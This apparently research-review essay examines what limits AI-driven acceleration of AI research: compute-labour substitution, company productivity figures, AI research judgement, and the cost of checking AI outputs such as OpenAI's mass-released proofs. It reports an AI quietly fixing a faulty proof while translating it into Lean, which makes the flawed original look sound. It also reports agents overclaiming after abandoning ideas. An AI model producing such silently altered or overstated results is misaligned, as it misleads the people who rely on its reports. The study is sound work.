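The slope, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers good substitutes.

They then tried a second version, because a company may care less about raw computing power than about how many experiments it can run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on computing power, as expected if they couldn't do without the experiments. The second version gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra reasoning achieves nothing without extra experiments.

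| Data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The results mostly agree within each version, so more checks of this kind won't settle which version is right. The first version's result in the last row is just below 1, but the ceiling this implies is still too high to matter much.

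The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is especially damaging to the second version, because the assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant in the data, which therefore can't show how companies adjusted that number when the price rose. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which trial runs took 90%, looks very different from a ratio of one to three, presumably because the two sources define training differently. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

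With such weak data, the arguments matter more. People who expect reasoning to replace experiments point out that researchers can choose their trials more carefully and learn more from small ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the computing power for one large experiment is enough for 1,000 small ones. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change σ. Small trials would help sustain an acceleration only if AI systems' advantage over people in extrapolating from them kept growing.

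On the other side, Epoch AI argues that inputs complement each other in many parts of the economy, including manufacturing, so AI research probably works the same way. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, it also says that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly inputs complement each other in AI research. Manufacturing is a rather distant comparison, because a machine operator usually can't multiply a press's output by thinking harder, while a researcher can sometimes find a test that needs much less computing power.

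The findings on small and large models suggest a more specific limit, which is that better algorithms may stop helping unless training runs also grow. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also note that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers could look for algorithms that suit small models.

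Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges that a fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training a new generation of models can take months. It predicts that both will slow progress but describes workarounds as plausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question open because it models only whether AI can replace human researchers and explicitly sets aside limits on experimental compute.

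AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly vary how much labour and computing power its research teams get, then compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would barely help, but doubling both would help a lot, then researchers and computing power are strong complements.

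OpenAI has published one small piece of evidence that computing power for experiments is scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted where researchers could run its Astra model. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently had other experiments ready to run, although the figures don't measure how useful those experiments were.

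### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Both companies made these measurements themselves, and both sell the models they measured.

OpenAI counts 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. This measures how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much as one that solves the problem in the same time. Before June 2026, the agents' total was still below the human total, which includes managers and people who build research infrastructure. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, now uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

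OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with no clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to intervene at least once. If each such task takes half an hour of a researcher's attention, one researcher can handle at most 16 in an eight-hour day, no matter how fast the agents become or how many run at once.

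In August 2026, experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly during that time, so agents may account for only part of the increase. It doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with measures like this one, and says computing power may become a more important limit as others ease.

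At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. If Claude writes 200 lines where an engineer would have written 50, the measure quadruples without any extra research being done.

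The fourfold gain in the threshold calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff. They estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report the month before. It criticised the small sample and the questions' wording and lack of detail, and noted that its own research had found it hard to get accurate answers to similar surveys. METR also warned that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument. The March poll is therefore weak evidence, whether for a large gain or for a lack of risk.

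More code also needs more review. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has a version of Claude review proposed changes too, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This may ease the bottleneck, but someone still has to decide how far to trust Claude's reviews.

Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a model without good research judgement could still speed up the field a great deal. That seems plausible for the routine work, but it makes computing power more important, because scaling up would still require chips even if AI agents did the fixing. Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a company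 can run and how quickly.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says its agents set the direction of research. Very little of the text and code that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning, and OpenAI's researchers still choose priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals.

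Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is getting better at smaller research decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, these results show that newer models did better, but not that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

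## Choosing which questions and ideas to pursue

Research judgement matters more when ideas are easy to produce. Suppose an AI system gives a laboratory 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are right, and the laboratory can test only 20. If the laboratory chooses at random, it finds 0.4 right ideas on average, and about two times in three it finds none.

Suppose someone screens the proposals first, perhaps by reading them or running quick simulations. The screen keeps 80% of the right ideas and 10% of the wrong ones, so it passes 16 right ideas and 98 wrong ones, 114 in all. Testing 20 of these finds about 2.8 right ideas (20 × 16/114). That is seven times as many as before with the same number of tests, even though six of every seven ideas that pass the screen are wrong.

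Screening helps only when ideas outnumber tests. A laboratory with 20 ideas and room for 20 tests would test them all. With 40 ideas, perfect judgement could double the number of right ideas it finds compared with choosing at random, and with 1,000 ideas it could multiply that number by 50. The table covers screens of varying quality for the 1,000 ideas.

| Right ideas kept | Wrong ideas kept | Ideas that pass | Right ideas found in 20 tests | Tests per right idea |
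|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no screen) | 100% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 50 |
| 80% | 30% | 310 | 1.0 | 19 |
| 50% | 10% | 108 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 80% | 10% | 114 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 100% | 10% | 118 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 80% | 5% | 65 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 80% | 1% | 26 | 12.4 | 1.6 |

Because wrong ideas are so common, the number of them that the screen rejects matters most. Keeping every right idea instead of 80% raises the result only from 2.8 to 3.4, while halving the number of wrong ideas that pass raises it to 4.9. Better reasoning could also get around the limit set by Amdahl's law, because a good screen greatly reduces the number of experiments a laboratory needs for each discovery, as the last column shows.

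Extra ideas don't help by themselves. If the laboratory had 10,000 proposals and 200 were right, the same screen would pass 1,140, and 20 tests would still find 2.8 right ones, on average. If the extra proposals were worse, so that only 1% of the 10,000 were right, the tests would find 1.5. A screen that ranks ideas, instead of just passing or rejecting them, would gain something from a larger supply, as in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening. Ideas also differ in importance, so a laboratory may sensibly test an idea that is less likely to be right if the result would matter more.

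### What AI researchers think is missing

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

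Two interviewees thought that AI could easily produce many ideas and that the difficulty lay in telling the good ones from the bad. They called this validation, meaning judging ideas before anyone has tested them. A doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which, and AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

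A more optimistic researcher at an AI company said that models couldn't rank their own answers until recently, and expected human time to stop limiting progress once models could rank them well enough.

The interviews give a good idea of the arguments but not of how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The models have also improved a great deal since the interviews.

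### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Most screening relies on somebody reading a proposal and deciding whether it sounds promising. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well this works. They started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and the others by an AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Other experts had already rated all the proposals.

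Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics they knew, and gave each a random idea from those topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers rated these papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or an AI.

| Average rating out of 10 | AI ideas as proposals | AI ideas once carried out | Human ideas as proposals | Human ideas once carried out |
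|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up slightly behind on every measure, though with so few projects this final difference could be due to chance. People who read a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while those who read the finished paper could see the results, the missing comparisons and the cost. One of the AI's proposals relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

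The study also suggests that experts had trouble telling which proposals would succeed. The correlation between the ideas' initial and later overall ratings was −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 for the 19 human ones. With so few ideas, Si and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But if these figures are roughly right, a panel of experts selecting from these proposals would have done little better than picking at random.

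Newer work has tried to automate the screening of hypotheses. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested language models on 1,323 published papers from 12 fields. For each paper, the models received the background, the research question, the real hypothesis and 15 plausible but wrong ones. When asked to rank the candidates, GPT-5 put the real hypothesis first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice.

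Their other method measured how well a model could predict the words of each hypothesis after reading the background, and chose the most predictable one. It was right 33% of the time on average across seven smaller models. Both methods usually chose wrongly, but the first did 2.7 times as well as chance and the second 5.3 times. That improvement would be very useful to a laboratory that could test only one of the 16 hypotheses.

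These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work on new research, because the hypotheses had already been published and a model might have read the paper or later work that mentioned it. A method that chooses the most predictable hypothesis may also do badly on ideas that contradict what a field believes, and some of those are the most valuable. Rajwal and colleagues criticise AI judges for favouring conventional ideas, but their own method could have the same fault. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of a related problem in AI reviewers, which focus too much on technical soundness and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers.

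Another approach is to train a model on real outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains one to predict which of two ideas from public leaderboards will score better. This avoids relying on experts' opinions of proposals, but it works only for ideas whose value a benchmark can measure.

### Choosing the next experiment

AI does much better when it can learn from results as it goes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A person or an AI model chose each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate coding agent always wrote and ran the code. This separated research judgement from programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

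They compared the models with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, so recent models have gained more in speed than in the quality of their final results.

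This is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well when someone has already defined the problem and can score the results quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback, and they say this may make the models look better than they would in other research. For example, a biologist deciding which process in a cell to study can't score that choice within an hour.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave AI agents more freedom. Six models read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five cheap experiments for each paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team. They also predicted the results and ranked the experiments. To test the rankings, other AI agents then tried to run every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones.

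AI judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but thought only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the agent had written down first, so the ranking step may have added little. All three judges were AI models, and two of them had also made some of the proposals, so human experts might have valued the experiments differently.

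The proposals were also rather similar. About 44% matched an experiment on a list of obvious follow-ups that the models had written separately. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

### When nobody supplies a score

Early tests of AI on whole research projects often used peer review. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, an AI system called Carl wrote four papers in 2025, with varying amounts of human help, and reviewers who didn't know an AI had written them accepted three for an AI conference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the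 decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked people who had already spent months on a question to judge an AI agent's answer to it. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The questions were how to control a language model's personality traits and how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional money for computing.

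The agents did all the engineering, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck there. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the original authors gave the resulting papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

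The authors said the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on them after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, with more than four days left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, but its evidence was far too weak to show this.

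The agents also had access to useful criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but neither started again with a better design, though both left more than half of their AI budget unspent. They seemed to lack the judgement to decide what to do once an idea had failed. It is less clear whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

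Two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches, and several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose these limitations. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and got similar results, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have come out since. The reviewers criticized specific faults in the data and reasoning, so bias alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. The experiment is good evidence about these agents in mid-2026, but weak evidence of how long the problem will last.

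A much larger study also suggests that the difficulty begins after agents choose a general direction. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the research that human communities went on to do. The agents had less trouble finding the directions people pursued than turning them into the concrete approaches people used. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, who can also overlook good ideas, so it doesn't quite test whether the agents' ideas were worse.

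### If everyone chooses the same topics

A choice that makes sense for one scientist can be bad for a field if everybody makes it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looks for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, going back to 1980. The researchers trained a language model to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI, and the model's decisions mostly agreed with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

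Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building much on each other's work.

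The most likely reason is that some topics have more data than others. AI use was more common on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority made little difference. Questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, may therefore get less attention.

These findings don't show that AI made scientists more productive or science narrower. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, and they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. The narrowing is a modest difference between AI papers and other papers. Since AI papers were less than 1% of the total, science as a whole could have become broader over the same period.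 Most of the data predate the wide use of language models, so AI agents that propose their own questions could have a different effect, although the similar proposals in Kanke's study are not encouraging.

DeBardeleben describes how the same thing could happen inside one research programme. If a laboratory ranks its projects one at a time, each may look plausible even if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. In the earlier example, 20 tests of screened ideas find 2.8 right ones on average and find none less than 5% of the time. If all the ideas depended on one assumption with a 50% chance of being true, the average could still be 2.8, but the laboratory would find none about half the time. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could prove the shared assumption wrong. He also suggests using several AI models with different starting assumptions, but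 warns that their agreement means little if they learned from the same data.

### Can AI take over the choice?

DeBardeleben argues more broadly that cheap reasoning makes four other things the scarce resources in science. These are selection (deciding which questions and proposals deserve more work); physical access to instruments, materials and observations; validation (working out which claims the evidence supports); and institutional choice (deciding what to fund, what to act on and which risks to accept).

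In DeBardeleben's account, a research programme first has to decide which searches, simulations and analyses its AI agents should spend computing power on, and then which few results should go to a laboratory. Mistakes in the second decision waste much more time and resources than mistakes in the first. But even in the first, it can be hard to know when to stop. DeBardeleben cites an AI system that ran for up to 2,000 rounds, connecting scientific concepts. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts no longer took it further from where it had started, though it kept finding new links between them. At that point, an experiment might have been more useful than another round.

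Selection looks like the easiest of the four for AI to take over because so much of it is reasoning, but it also needs some things that, as DeBardeleben points out, reasoning can't supply, including missing facts and decisions about what matters. If two drug targets look equally good on the existing evidence, more thought won't show which one is better. Or suppose one project would probably bring slight relief to a million people, and another has a small chance of curing a rare fatal disease. An AI system could estimate the odds, but choosing between the projects also depends on how much weight to give each outcome, and someone has to answer for that choice.

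Still, AI may well come to do the parts of selection that consist of reasoning. It could be useful without perfect judgement, because the people it would assist or replace aren't very good at choosing ideas either. The ratings in Si and colleagues' study predicted almost nothing, and the NeurIPS committees often disagreed. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that the best models may already choose experiments better than experts when the problem is fixed and the feedback is quick.

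The evidence is much weaker for choosing the problem itself or knowing when to abandon an approach. These skills are hard to train because results arrive slowly, but this practical obstacle may not be permanent. For now, organisations seem to be leaving these choices to people. Kanke cites a risk assessment of four leading AI companies in which METR found no sign that they left research plans or spending decisions to agents.

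If AI learned to select ideas perfectly, the laboratory in the example with 1,000 proposals would test 20 right ideas instead of 2.8, about seven times as many. Every test would then succeed, so the laboratory could make more discoveries only by running more tests.

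## Checking what AI systems produce

Once a laboratory has chosen an idea, an AI system may write the proof, the program or the analysis. Someone then has to check it, and checking can use up much of the time that AI saves.

Suppose a task takes a person H hours. With AI, she spends s hours setting the task up and c hours checking the output. The output is usable with probability q, and if it isn't, she does the task herself. Her average time in hours is

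T = s + c + (1 − q)H

Say an AI system is given a task that would take a person ten hours. Set-up takes half an hour, checking takes two hours, and the output has a 70% chance of being usable. If it isn't usable, the person does the whole task, so the expected total is 0.5 + 2 + (0.3 × 10) = 5.5 hours. If checking takes six hours instead, the total is 9.5 hours, and AI saves only half an hour. AI saves time on average only when set-up and checking together take less than seven hours, which is the chance of a usable output multiplied by the time the task would take a person.

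| Chance of a usable output (q) | Total with 0.5 hours of checking | With 2 hours | With 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 4 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Better models don't remove the problem by themselves, as the bottom row shows. Even if a model is always right, the task still takes 6.5 hours if its users don't know this and spend six hours checking every output.

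### Errors that nobody notices

The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the person redoes fewer tasks, so her average time falls from 5.5 hours to 4.9 and the work seems to go faster. But 6% of all outputs are now wrong but undetected, which is about one in 13 of the outputs she accepts.

How much time the missed errors waste depends on what she does with the work. If each one wastes another ten hours, the average goes back up to 5.5 hours. If each wastes 100 hours, perhaps because a laboratory runs an experiment based on a faulty analysis, the average is 10.9 hours, and she would have done better without AI, on the generous assumption that she makes no mistakes of her own. So thorough checking is most useful just before a time-consuming step.

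### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best checking tools of any field. In formal languages such as Lean, the definitions, theorem and proof are all written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof or assume something convenient as an extra axiom, but a reader can have the computer list both.

If the code passes without such shortcuts, the theorem is true as the code states it, and nobody has to read the proof to check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. For example, a bad definition can be one that no object satisfies, which makes every claim about such objects true and the theorem empty.

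Reading the statements can be far less work than reading the proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a set of results in August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, the organisers likewise review each new problem carefully, while a program verifies the solutions.

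### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the problems, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original questions.

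The risk of mistranslation varies a great deal. One manuscript claims a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced. The proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement of the result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mistranslation.

OpenAI withdrew three of the remaining manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reported. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems,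 though another account credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate, and Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. But the count includes only errors that somebody had found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

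Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 and OpenAI released results on 372, or 9%. Outsiders don't know whether the model recognised its other attempts as failures or produced thousands of wrong proofs that OpenAI filtered out. For users, q would be very different in these two cases.

If a specialist needed 80 hours to check each of the roughly 216 families without a complete Lean proof, the work would take one person about 17,000 hours, or nine years. Hundreds of mathematicians could finish it in weeks, but only a few people can follow any given paper, and they have other work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

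The manuscripts also depend on one another. One claims to settle a long-standing question about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, and it relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. An error in either result could invalidate its proof, much as the sign error affected three papers.

### When the code and the paper disagree

The paper accompanying a correct Lean proof can still be wrong. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for a moving fluid always have well-behaved solutions, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they don't. Its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

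Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the two use different arguments. In one step, according to the paper, controlling four extra derivatives of one function is enough to bound another. The Lean code requires control of five, so it proves a weaker result. In another step, both the bounds and the methods of proving them differ.

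An AI system can correct a mistake in a proof while translating it into Lean, so the Lean version can pass even though the original proof is wrong. In a school-level example, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The theorem is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Astra returned Lean code with the correct factors, and the code passed. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

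Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This is a claim about the worst cases and doesn't show that ordinary papers are hard to translate. The more modest, practical danger is that a mathematician who builds on one step from the paper may be relying on something Lean never checked.

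### Proofs that nobody understands

People may take longer to understand an AI's proof than a computer takes to check it. A computer verified the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day, but about two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that another of OpenAI's proofs, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, removed technical difficulties from his work, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands it. His comments appeared in the *Financial Times*, as relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

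Poor writing is one reason AI results are hard to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician at Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, had a better impression of the papers he looked at, which he thought were better at citing other people's work. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group that OpenAI consulted called the release the start of a process and said people still needed time to understand the results.

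How much this slows research depends on what people want from a theorem. If they only need to know that it is true, they can use it once Lean accepts the proof and an expert has read the statement, but they have to read the proof to learn a method for the next problem. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. According to Scientific American, mathematicians examined one of OpenAI's earlier results and found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

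Sometimes outsiders can't check a result at all. In late October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. This spares everyone else from reading a proof that may be wrong, but it leaves a few people to check a very long proof.

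### Software

Programmers check code mainly by reading it and running tests. Tests are quick, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and code that passes them can still be hard to maintain.

METR tried to measure whether AI saves time once checking its output is included. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

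The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. As a rough illustration, if 44% of the AI's work is accepted and a task takes two hours by hand, set-up and checking must take less than 53 minutes in total for AI to save time on average. This would be hard to achieve on a large project with many unwritten conventions.

The trial used models from early 2025, so the 19% is now mostly of historical interest. The programmers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many estimates of the time AI saves come from asking people.

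In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and others left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Both choices probably made AI look less useful than it was.

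Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased the amount of code programmers wrote much more than the number of new versions they released. This could be because reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship took as long as before, or because some of the extra code wasn't worth releasing.

### Papers and peer review

In publishing, the person who saves time with AI usually isn't the one who checks the work. A researcher may write a paper in half the time, but the journal still needs several people to review it.

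Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to identify papers that a language model had probably helped to write. Once authors started using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who hadn't, depending on the repository. The gains were largest for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%, which suggests that AI helps people who write in a second language. But if every author wrote 36% more papers and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each reviewer would have 36% more work.

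The extra papers are also harder to judge. More complex prose made papers written without AI more likely to be published, but AI-assisted papers less likely to be. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Good writing used to give editors a quick, though unreliable, first impression of a paper's quality. Without it, they have to read more carefully or rely on authors' reputations, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

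The study can't prove that AI caused the rise in output. People may start using AI because they already have several papers to write, and the detection method misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. The data also end before models arrived that can do much more than polish prose.

The number of papers to review has grown a great deal since then. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the 2026 edition of ICLR had received about 19,500 submissions and 75,800 reviews, 2.7 times the 28,000 reviews of two years earlier. The number of reviews per paper hardly changed, so the increase came almost entirely from the growth in submissions. AI is only one reason submissions grew, since the field has also attracted more researchers. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI.

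Mathematics journals have a similar problem. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (Currier, 2026) quotes a June 2026 *New York Times* article that mentions editors' complaints about the many plausible AI-generated papers and proofs that turn out to be wrong. Mathematicians find the errors hard to spot. In terms of the time balance, q is low, c is high, and the burden falls on the editors.

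### Can AI do the checking?

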